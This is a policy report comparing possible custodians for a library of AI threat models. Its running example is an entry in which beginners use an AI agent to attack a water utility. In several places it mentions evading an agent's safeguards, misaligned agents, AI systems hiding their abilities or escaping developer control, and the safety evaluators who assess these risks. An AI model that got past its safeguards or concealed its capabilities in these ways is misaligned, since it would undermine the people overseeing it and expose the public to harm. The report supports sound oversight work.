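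### Two changes of name

The American office opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered the government to rename AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on another agency.

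The larger change in the office's visible work came with its first renaming. Under its original name, it published a pre-release test of a model, done jointly with AISI. Since June 2025, every assessment of a named model on its news list has been of a Chinese model. But two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden, and it worked with AISI again in July 2026.

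There is less sign that the second renaming altered the work. The draft on uplift has almost the same kind of title as the earlier draft on benchmarks, with "SI" in place of "AI". Even this is a nuisance for a library because, as Croxton points out in *Super Intelligence* (2026), "superintelligence" was already a technical term. Researchers generally use it for AI far more capable than any human. A foreign reader might think an entry on "SI-driven" attacks on water utilities described a machine that doesn't exist yet, rather than a criminal using a commercial agent.

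Personnel changes have probably done more damage than name changes. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House. NIST's director has been in charge since then. A library needs someone who remembers why an assumption is there, which is harder to ensure when the center has had three heads in four months.

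The White House has also moved closer to the center's daily work. In October it planned to put three of the center's senior officials under two of its own, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report in *The Information*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the ABC News story fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money, and both views could prove right.

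### Did CAISSI stop publishing?

Several accounts say that the administration silenced the center in June 2026. The claim comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of June 9. Republican senator Budd cited that report in *CAISI Letter* (2026) when he asked the White House to let the center publish its research. Transformer states as fact that the administration stopped the center's model assessments in June, and the ABC News story from November says the center "has stopped publishing its research".

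Taken literally, that is wrong. The news list that NIST keeps for the center includes all of the following from after the *Journal*'s report:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16
- a joint assessment with AISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July
- an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14
- guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI
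- the November draft on uplift

The administration may still have imposed a narrower restriction. The list has no assessment of an American company's model since June, but it has none from the preceding twelve months either, so the June instruction can't be the whole explanation. The assessments may also cover less than before. Khanna's letter cites reporting that the center dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest work on Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan called for publishing such findings where appropriate. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without giving a reason.

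Silence about American models would seriously handicap a custodian, because the most capable agents come from American companies and tests of those agents would supply the best evidence for steps 3 and 4 of the utility entry. CAISSI could perhaps use the results privately and publish only the conclusion, but readers would then have to trust an office whose superiors can decide what it publishes.

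### What a government can offer in return

One argument for a government custodian is its access to intelligence. In explaining its approach to evaluations, UK AISI argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to build national-security information into their tests. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. CAISI coordinates with the American intelligence agencies and the departments of defense, energy and homeland security. People in these organizations might know about an attempted attack on a utility long before a consortium or a nonprofit did.

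A government may also learn more from AI developers in future. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If those reports reached the custodian, it could check the assumption about beginners against real cases without relying on each company to volunteer information. But the reports might stay with the task force.

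Neither institute sells AI models, so neither loses money when an entry is harsh or a launch is delayed. The main objection to the Frontier Model Forum therefore doesn't apply to them. But ministers and presidents have their own interests. The Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to another department for that reason. An administration that wants American companies to win a race with China might dislike a demanding threat model for much the same reasons the companies would.

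Public accountability helps with this, though slowly. After the reports of a restriction in June, a Republican senator asked the White House to let the center publish, and in August a Democratic representative asked the Commerce Department to justify the restriction. By contrast, no elected official can require the Forum to explain why it rejected a scenario. But legislators' questions come after the event, and officials can give vague answers. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Legislators would have more concrete information to work with if the center had to publish every rejected entry with reasons, unless a named official certified that this would be dangerous.

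AISI currently looks stronger on money, staff and continuity, but the companies that matter most have more reason to listen to CAISI. The American government could undermine either institute.

### Would the proposed laws give anyone the job?

Several bills would change the American center's position. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's role into law and raise its authorized funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. That would make the center harder for a president to abolish. But the act would keep the center's functions roughly as they are now, and it would not compel developers to cooperate or require the center to maintain common threat models.

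The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, sets out how it would divide the work:

- Large developers would write, follow and publish their own frameworks, including thresholds for catastrophic risk and methods of risk assessment.
- An under secretary of commerce would make rules on the minimum contents of those frameworks and license independent verifiers.
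- The very largest developers would have to hire one of these verifiers to examine their governance, monitoring and safeguards.

Each developer would therefore still do most of its own threat modeling, as it does under the state laws. The verifiers would check a company's work but wouldn't supply a common scenario to check it against.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and *Politico* published it on October 16. The draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). Neither provision assigns anyone to write threat models, but the second would create a need for them, because a government lawyer would have to explain to the judge who might cause the catastrophe and how the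 model would help.

The most promising opening for a library is the power the FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary to set minimum contents for developers' frameworks. A rule could require every framework to address each entry in a recognized library or explain why it doesn't apply. Developers would keep their own frameworks but work from a common set of attackers. The under secretary would still have to choose whose library to recognize. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

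## Judging a standards body as custodian

Regulators often turn to a standards body when they need a technical document to recognize. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for use worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC publish them for Europe. All four are private associations of national standards organizations, such as Britain's BSI, whereas NIST is part of the US government. The four associations' procedures are too slow for writing the library's entries, but they could do well at the smaller job of standardizing what an entry must contain.

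### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The joint rulebook of ISO/IEC (2026) divides the work into stages. Experts write the text, and national bodies comment and vote on it.

| Stage | What happens | Official time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the committee's voting members must support the idea, and at least four or five must supply experts. | 12-week vote, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it |
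| Working draft | The experts write until they agree on a text. | No fixed time |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the experts revise. The committee can repeat or skip this stage. | 8 to 16 weeks per round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote. Two-thirds of the committee members' votes must be in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes against. | 12-week vote |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text. The chair skips this stage if the enquiry led to no technical changes. | 6-week vote |
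| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes. | Up to 6 weeks |
| Review | The committee confirms, revises or withdraws the standard. | Within 5 years for a first edition, then up to 12 years after each confirmation |

At the default lengths, the three votes and one round of comments take 38 weeks. Drafting takes additional time, and the committee's staff may take another 16 weeks after the enquiry vote to prepare the final text. The central office cancels any project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year. If somebody had proposed the utility entry in November 2026, the votes and comments alone would last until about August 2027.

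Revisions go through most of the same stages. ISO and IEC have a quick procedure for corrections, but they use it only to fix errors and explicitly not to update outdated information, which is what a custodian would most often need to do.

When the need is urgent, a committee can move faster by adopting another organization's published document as a "Publicly Available Specification." This requires a simple majority in a single eight-week vote. The specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

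### Late standards for the EU's AI Act

CEN and CENELEC use a similar sequence of drafts, comments and national votes, but some of their standards also have a legal effect. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. A threat-model library with that status would matter to every developer selling in Europe, including those that never joined the Frontier Model Forum.

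The record on AI is discouraging. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The original deadline was April 2025 according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), or August 2025 according to Euronews (2025). A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to take effect.

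By October 2025 that date looked doubtful too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts, and CEN-CENELEC would skip the final vote if the enquiry result was positive. Comments from the enquiry could then be addressed only in the next version.

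The first of these standards to gain legal effect was EN 18286, on quality management. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported the British edition in July 2026. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on October 19, about 41 months after the original request, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). The EU had meanwhile postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*).

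The standard on AI risk management, the closest of the set to threat modeling, is still a draft. A Luxembourg government fact sheet on Portail Qualité lists it among 35 documents in development, compared with 18 published. Even when finished, it will cover high-risk applications rather than the general-purpose models that a threat-model library is mainly about.

JTC 21, the committee in charge, told the Council that the work took so long because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of its experts had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with their scope and level of detail.

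Some of this wouldn't apply to a library, because a committee could take threat models one at a time, while JTC 21 had to write several interlocking standards for a new law. But the committee would still need consensus, and people may find it harder to agree on how skilled a criminal gang is than on how a company should keep its records. Even with the reforms the Commission proposed in October 2026, the average standard would take four years, down from six, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

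### Who sits on the committees

National bodies appoint most of the experts who write a standard. Under the ISO and IEC rules, these experts act in a personal capacity, even if they work for a company that the standard will affect. According to a copy of the ISO rules published by the software project Metanorma, the costs of a standard include experts' time and travel, and national bodies' dues provide most of the funding for the central offices in Geneva. Employers usually pay for the experts' time. A large AI company can afford to send an engineer to meetings for three years, but a water utility or a small charity may not be able to.

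The EU tries to correct this imbalance by granting about €4.2 million a year to four organizations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in standard-setting on all subjects. All four follow JTC 21's work, and the small-business organization leads the working group on risk management. The Commission says grants cover most of these organizations' costs but concedes that they still struggle with the length of the process.

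It is hard to find out how much influence AI companies have on JTC 21. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission has no official figures, and an independent could be a consultant with corporate clients. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent when they use information from the meetings.

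The Ombudsman closed the case on November 25. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and credited the Commission with a meaningful review of finished standards, but urged it to press standards bodies to be more open. The missing affiliations would be a serious problem for a threat-model library, because an employee of an assessed firm could argue that the utility scenario was unrealistic without the public learning who employed them.

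The voting rules give some protection. Companies don't vote on ISO and IEC standards, so to block an entry they would have to persuade enough national bodies to vote against it. During drafting, the committee's leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition from an important interest, but they can go ahead if they fail. ISO and IEC don't count a national body's vote against a draft unless it gives technical reasons. Any custodian could usefully copy that last rule.

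### The Code of Practice took less than ten months

The EU produced a code of practice for general-purpose models without waiting for a standard. Its AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Work began on September 30, 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and released the final text on July 10, 2025. They missed their May deadline by ten weeks but finished far sooner than JTC 21. The European Commission has since endorsed the Code, according to its *General FAQ*.

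The chairs could work quickly because they decided on the wording themselves after hearing comments, with no need for consensus or national votes. This also made access to the chairs valuable. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that leading AI developers got dedicated workshops with the chairs, while other participants had less chance to influence them. Meta still refused to sign the Code, arguing that it went further than the AI Act.

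Independent chairs would suit a library better than a standards committee would. They could settle a disputed assumption, give their reasons and move on to the next entry. They would need to publish records of their meetings with developers, so that outsiders could see who had asked for which change. The job would have to be permanent, whereas the Code's chairs had a single text to deliver. The Code itself doesn't provide a shared library, since it leaves companies to write their own scenarios.

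### Paywalls and secret annexes

ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their drafts and standards, and national bodies sell copies. If the library's entry on an attack against water companies were an ISO standard, a water company might have to pay to read it.

European law is moving toward free access to standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest justified disclosing standards that form part of EU law. In October 2026 the Commission proposed putting such standards in free repositories. But the Commission interprets the ruling as covering a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it, so drafts and minutes can stay private. An international standard that no EU law relies on could also stay behind a paywall.

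Secrecy is harder to arrange than free access. At the enquiry stage, ISO and IEC send the full draft to all national bodies, and Iran's standards organization is a member of ISO. A custodian could hardly send that organization the design of the mock utility network when hackers backed by Iran are suspected of a real attack on a power plant. The ordinary procedure doesn't let some members vote on text that others can't see, so another body would have to keep any hazardous details outside the standard.

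International reach doesn't guarantee legal standing, either. ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, when the EU needed one on quality management. The Commission rejected it for that purpose, partly because the standard and the AI Act define "risk" in fundamentally different ways. Any regulator whose law predates an ISO threat-model library could reject the library for the same reason.

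### Standardizing the form of an entry

A compromise would let a standards body define the fields of an entry and the procedure for reviewing it, while another body wrote the content. The form should change much less often than the threats do, so a slow procedure would do less harm. It also contains nothing that would help an attacker. For the utility entry, the work could divide like this:

| Field | What the standard could fix | What the other body would write |
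|---|---|---|
| Actor | A common set of attributes and scales, such as Zhang's six | Five people with little hacking skill, under $50,000 and a month to spend |
| Steps | Numbered steps, a scale for how much AI helps at each, and a stated comparison without AI | The route from the office network to the pumps, and the rating of each step |
| Harm | Units, such as people affected, days of disruption and cost | Several days of unreliable water for a region |
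| Evidence | The date, source and type of each item | The laboratory tests and the attacks of August to October 2026 |
| Assumptions | A separate line for each, with the finding that would overturn it | Beginners can direct a capable agent |
| Version | Numbering, a list of changes and an expiry date | 1.0, November 2026 |

The standard could also set a deadline for decisions, require reviewers to declare their employers, and require the custodian to answer every objection in writing. ISO and IEC already require their committees to respond to all comments.

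ISO already divides work this way for country codes. The standard defines how the codes work, and a maintenance agency updates the list when countries change. The rules allow such an agency for any standard that needs frequent changes, but ISO's management board appoints the agency's members and must authorize it to make updates. A threat-model custodian would be more independent if it stayed outside ISO and used the published form.

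A standard form would make entries comparable, but they could still disagree. Someone would still have to decide which attacker every developer should test for, as with NIST's draft guidance on uplift.

Some disputes about content would also become disputes about the form. For instance, OpenAI and Amazon use different baselines for biological uplift. If the standard required one of these baselines for every entry, that choice would partly determine which models look dangerous, and companies would have good reason to fight over it. A rule that each entry must state its baseline would be much easier to agree on, and would leave the choice to the body that writes the entries. The form would also need an alternative actor field for cases where an AI system escapes its developer's control, because budget and hacking experience describe human attackers.

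These problems are easier to find by writing entries than by debating the form in committee. A custodian could publish a trial version of the form, use it for the first dozen entries, and fix the fields that drafters misunderstood. The custodian could then offer the form to ISO and IEC as a Publicly Available Specification, which would need only the eight-week vote.

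## Judging an independent nonprofit as custodian

A nonprofit could write and revise the entries without waiting for national votes. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, has done similar work for more than a decade. It maintains ATT&CK, a free public catalog of the methods hackers use, and runs CVE, a numbered list of publicly reported software flaws. ATT&CK is good evidence that a nonprofit can keep a shared catalog current. But CVE nearly stopped in April 2025 because it depended on one government contract.

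### How MITRE maintains ATT&CK

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders in Windows networks, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The catalog had around 100 behaviors when MITRE first published it, its project leader recalls in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. Version 20, which MITRE released on October 13, 2026, tracks 182 hacking groups. Its section on business networks and cloud services alone has 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A technique is a way of reaching a goal, such as copying stored passwords to get into more accounts.

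Anyone can propose a technique. On its *Contribute* page, MITRE asks for a short description, evidence that real attackers have used the technique, and an explanation of how it differs from the closest one already in the catalog. MITRE's team decides what to accept, favoring common techniques with clear public references, and doesn't promise everyone a reply. When it accepts a contribution, it shows the contributor the final text and gives them credit.

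Each technique has a version number. A large change takes it from 1.0 to 2.0, a smaller one takes it from 1.0 to 1.1, and a corrected typo doesn't change it. MITRE marks techniques that it has retired or replaced, and in October it restored one that had been missing from the catalog since version 11. MITRE's *Version History* shows a new release of the whole catalog every April and October since at least October 2023. Each release comes with one list of changes for people to read and another for software to process. A threat-model library could copy nearly all of this. A developer that had tested against version 1.0 of the utility entry could then look up what changed in version 1.1 and decide whether to test again.

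MITRE's rule on evidence would work less well for a library of AI threat models. MITRE rejects any technique that is hypothetical or has been seen only in a laboratory. Its FAQ also allows published research on methods close to what attackers already do, but the FAQ looks old, since it describes two parts of a catalog that now has three. The strict rule makes sense for ATT&CK, whose users have limited time and want to defend against real attacks first. But that rule would exclude the utility entry, because nobody has yet seen five beginners do what it describes.

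ATT&CK also doesn't contain the kind of threat models a library needs. Its techniques come in no fixed order and have no budget, deadline or estimate of harm. A drafter could still use them to describe the steps of an attack, and could cite ATT&CK's records of real campaigns as evidence. The October release added records of campaigns against American water utilities and of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

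Companies pay for part of the work. Some donate in return for public recognition and briefings with ATT&CK's leaders (MITRE, *Benefactors Program*). Others pay dues to join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where they fund and help direct research projects (MITRE, *Get Involved*). In February 2026, MITRE also announced a twelve-member council for ATT&CK that can only advise (MITRE, 2026). MITRE calls the council independent, although two members are MITRE staff and two others work for Microsoft and Google.

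These arrangements do little harm in ATT&CK because it describes hackers, who don't sit on the council. An AI library would be used to assess Microsoft and Google, so a briefing for donors would give some of them early notice of what they were about to be tested on.

### ATLAS and the difference between attacks on AI and attacks with AI

MITRE's sister catalog, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, as does NIST's draft taxonomy. Typically, someone tampers with a model's training data or tricks a chatbot into revealing private information. In the utility entry, the attackers instead use the AI agent as one of their tools. A company could defend its model against every attack in ATLAS and still sell an agent that explains how industrial pumps work to a criminal who asks.

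The two subjects overlap in one of the entry's assumptions, that the group can get past the agent's safeguards. Getting past them is an attack on an AI system, so the drafter could cite ATLAS instead of describing the attack again.

ATLAS's procedures may be a better example to follow than ATT&CK's. MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases and lets users filter techniques by maturity, which separates emerging threats from established ones. A library with the same feature could add the utility entry in November 2026 and mark it as emerging. Developers would know that the evidence was thin, and the custodian wouldn't have to wait until a town lost its water supply to add the entry.

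### The near-loss of the CVE list

Security teams use CVE numbers to make sure they are talking about the same flaw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the US government had been the system's only funder since it began in 1999. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) holds the contract with MITRE.

On Tuesday, April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that funding for the CVE program would run out the next day. New flaws would then have gone unlisted, and the program's website would eventually have shut down, according to The Record. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that late that night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it. The extension lasted 11 months. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million.

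CISA disputes that money was the problem. Hartman, then one of its senior officials, called the episode "a contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved in time. If so, the lesson for a library is slightly worse, because a funder that valued the program and had the money still came within hours of stopping it.

Other organizations prepared for it to happen again. Members of the CVE board announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation, and Luxembourg's computer incident center launched a decentralized numbering scheme, as The Stack reported at the time. The EU opened its own vulnerability database in May. The security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a successor that many governments would fund and run together.

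CISA argues that fragmentation, privatization or industry capture of the list would erode trust in it. CISA has an interest in keeping the program, but its concern about fragmentation is sound. If two rival libraries described attackers on water utilities differently, developers would be in roughly the same position as Amazon and Magic are now.

The CVE program's funding is more secure today. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, March 2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that the program seemed to have a protected line in CISA's budget. The CVE Foundation has begun to reconsider its plans. But MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a member of the program's own board, and one insider called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The 24-member board mostly advises, while MITRE makes the final decisions.

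Reliance on one American contract still worries people abroad. A European official expressed interest in supporting the program (Nextgov, *EU wants to support bedrock cyber vulnerability program, top official says*, 2026). In Washington, supporters planned to write CISA's role into law through the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). That was still a proposal in August, when officials warned that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

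The program also has far more work to do. It published more than 67,000 new flaws by mid-September 2026, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year, partly because AI finds flaws so quickly. CISA published a plan for better records in September. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), one expert says the plan ignored the main problem, a growing share of records that don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Others have asked whether an agency facing budget cuts should keep running the program.

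A single funder can be reliable. The US government paid for the list for 25 years without a break, and few charities can promise that. The problem was that users had one day's warning and no substitute. A library's custodian could guard against this with several funders and enough savings to operate for a year. It could also publish its contracts and let another body take over the entries if it closed.

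### Four nonprofits that already do some of the work

SaferAI, RAND, SecureBio and METR each have experience that a custodian would need, and they would bring different conflicts of interest.

SaferAI's published work is the closest to a library, since its staff contributed to Murray and colleagues' models and graded the companies' policies. It had also helped write one of those policies, G42's, so as custodian it would need a rule barring anyone who has advised a firm from decisions about that firm.

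RAND is a much older research institute that does much of its work for the US government. In 2024 its researchers sorted attackers who target AI companies into five levels, much like the scale in Murray and colleagues' models. Government work gives RAND experience with secret material, but a foreign developer might doubt its independence from Washington. One proposal would pair it with a civil-liberties group.

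SecureBio specializes in biological risks and helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, partly with money from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. It also evaluates models for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). If SecureBio wrote the library's biology entries, the public would want to know about both connections, though neither shows that AI developers influenced its results.

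METR focuses on risks from AI systems themselves, such as a model acting against its developer's wishes. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the organization takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. This rule is stricter than the one most auditors follow, since a company normally pays its own auditor.

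METR has also come closest to examining several competing companies for the same danger. In early 2026 it assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a pilot. The companies had a say in which private facts METR could disclose. Still, all four accepted assessment by the same outside body, and a shared library would need roughly that cooperation from them for every entry.

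### What developers let evaluators see and publish

METR lists 15 model assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. It did 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three, done without the company's involvement, covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download and test at any time. To study an unreleased model, a nonprofit needs the developer to give it access.

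The terms of those invitations changed in late 2026.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | What the company could do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post |
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Only the internal report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
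| METR staff at Anthropic, announced October 15, 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced in mid-November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Companies don't always use these powers. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. METR also disclosed OpenAI's right of approval in a note at the top of its 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. This openness is to METR's credit, but a reader can't check what an evaluator left out because it expected a veto.

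Under the October agreement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. Its test of independence is that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations.

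OpenAI's agreements are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations can publish independently, subject to the redactions and delays that OpenAI describes in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

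Better access would improve a library because evaluators could find problems earlier. Some dangers arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can't catch these. Embedded staff might also see records of how people use released models, which could show whether the utility entry's assumption about beginners is correct.

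METR might not be free to use such records, though. Its agreement with Anthropic is about assessing Anthropic's own risks, but a library entry would use the same evidence to assess every developer. Anthropic might consider that evidence commercially sensitive, or useful to criminals, and redact it. Even a narrow redaction could remove the one fact that justified a new version. OpenAI's right to request delays could also lengthen the update lag.

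### Independence from whom?

A nonprofit, like a government institute, has no AI models to sell, and unlike the institute, it doesn't answer to a minister. But it needs money, access and staff, and whoever provides any of these can gain influence over the library.

Donors can shape a library without asking for changes. If most of the money is for biological risks, the biology entries will be better researched and more up to date than those on water utilities. A donor may also own shares in a firm being assessed. The custodian could reduce both problems by taking general donations instead of funding for particular entries, and by publishing its donors' names and relevant holdings. It would probably raise less money that way.

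Dependence on access is harder to fix. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report. Anthropic could presumably end its arrangement with METR and accept the bad publicity.

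That publicity would put some pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have made public promises about outside evaluators, and both connect their arrangements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A custodian embedded at several firms would also be less harmed by losing its place at one. These are reasons for a company to behave well, but none gives the custodian a right of entry.

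Gyges wrote the criticism a month before Anthropic published its terms, and Anthropic's loss of its veto partly answers it. The objections about personal ties to AI companies remain. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Gyges points out that rules for accountants would treat living with or dating the people they audit as a conflict of interest.

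Accountants' independence rules work because there are many accountants. Far fewer people can judge whether an AI agent is hiding its abilities, and many of them learned to do so at a lab or expect to work at one later. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a library barred everyone with a friend or former colleague at an assessed firm, it might have nobody to write some of its entries.

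A more realistic rule would require people to declare such ties, abstain from votes on the firm concerned, and wait before taking a job there. Even a year's wait would be costly for a researcher, since the labs can pay far more than a charity.

The shortage varies by entry. The utility entry needs people who understand pumps and criminal gangs as much as people who understand AI models, and water companies and police forces employ many such people who have never worked with a lab. An entry on AI systems escaping human control would be harder to staff independently, because much of the relevant experience comes from working inside the firms under assessment.

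## Keeping the assessed firms from controlling the library

Any custodian will depend to some extent on the assessed firms for experienced staff, evidence and, in most plans, money. That dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a body meant to check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, through a series of decisions that each look reasonable but make an entry a little less demanding.

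The best-known American proposals of 2026 accept this dependence and try to contain it. They would create a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a government agency's supervision. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

### Five ways to weaken an entry

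Suppose one large developer would rather avoid the month-long trial with beginners that the utility entry calls for.

If that developer pays a fifth of the custodian's budget, it can influence the library without making any threats. The custodian's director may decide, while planning next year's spending, that work on water utilities can wait. Nobody could prove that the money affected the decision, because every custodian has to postpone something.

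If the developer had a seat on the board, it could vote against the entry, but amending the entry might work better. Its representative could suggest that the criminals have $5,000 and a week instead of $50,000 and a month. Testers using the amended entry would find almost nothing, even though its title hadn't changed.

Staff movement has a slower effect. An engineer on loan from the developer might draft step 4 and return to the company a year later. They may sincerely share the company's view that beginners can't direct an agent. A permanent employee who hopes to work for the developer one day also has a reason to be lenient toward it.

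The developer also controls evidence. It could report that it found no cases of a beginner directing an agent through an attack, without saying how many conversations it searched. The custodian would then have to treat the entry's main assumption as weak.

Leaving a threat model out of the library is the hardest kind of interference to detect. If a proposed entry on attacks against a utility never reaches a vote, testers don't build the mock network for it, and outsiders don't know that anyone suggested it. When a published entry gives the attacker an absurdly small budget, readers can at least see the figure and question it.

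### Four plans for an AI version of FINRA

Every American brokerage firm has to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members. Industry fees cover its $1.3 billion budget, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes rules for the SEC to approve, inspects its members, and can fine them or bar them from the business. In April, Thomas (2026) proposed in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Congress copy this arrangement for AI.

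In June, Google published a white paper that adopted FINRA's structure and called the new body a "FARO". In July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Hassabis, called for a similar standards body. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government plan (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). At the end of the month, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) set out a much more detailed design.

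The table compares the four plans. The column on Google's white paper relies on Thomas's description of it and on how FINRA works.

| | Google's white paper | Hassabis | Plan linked to Bessent | Thomas, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Industry fees, if it follows FINRA | Mostly industry | Unclear | A levy on companies that provide computing power |
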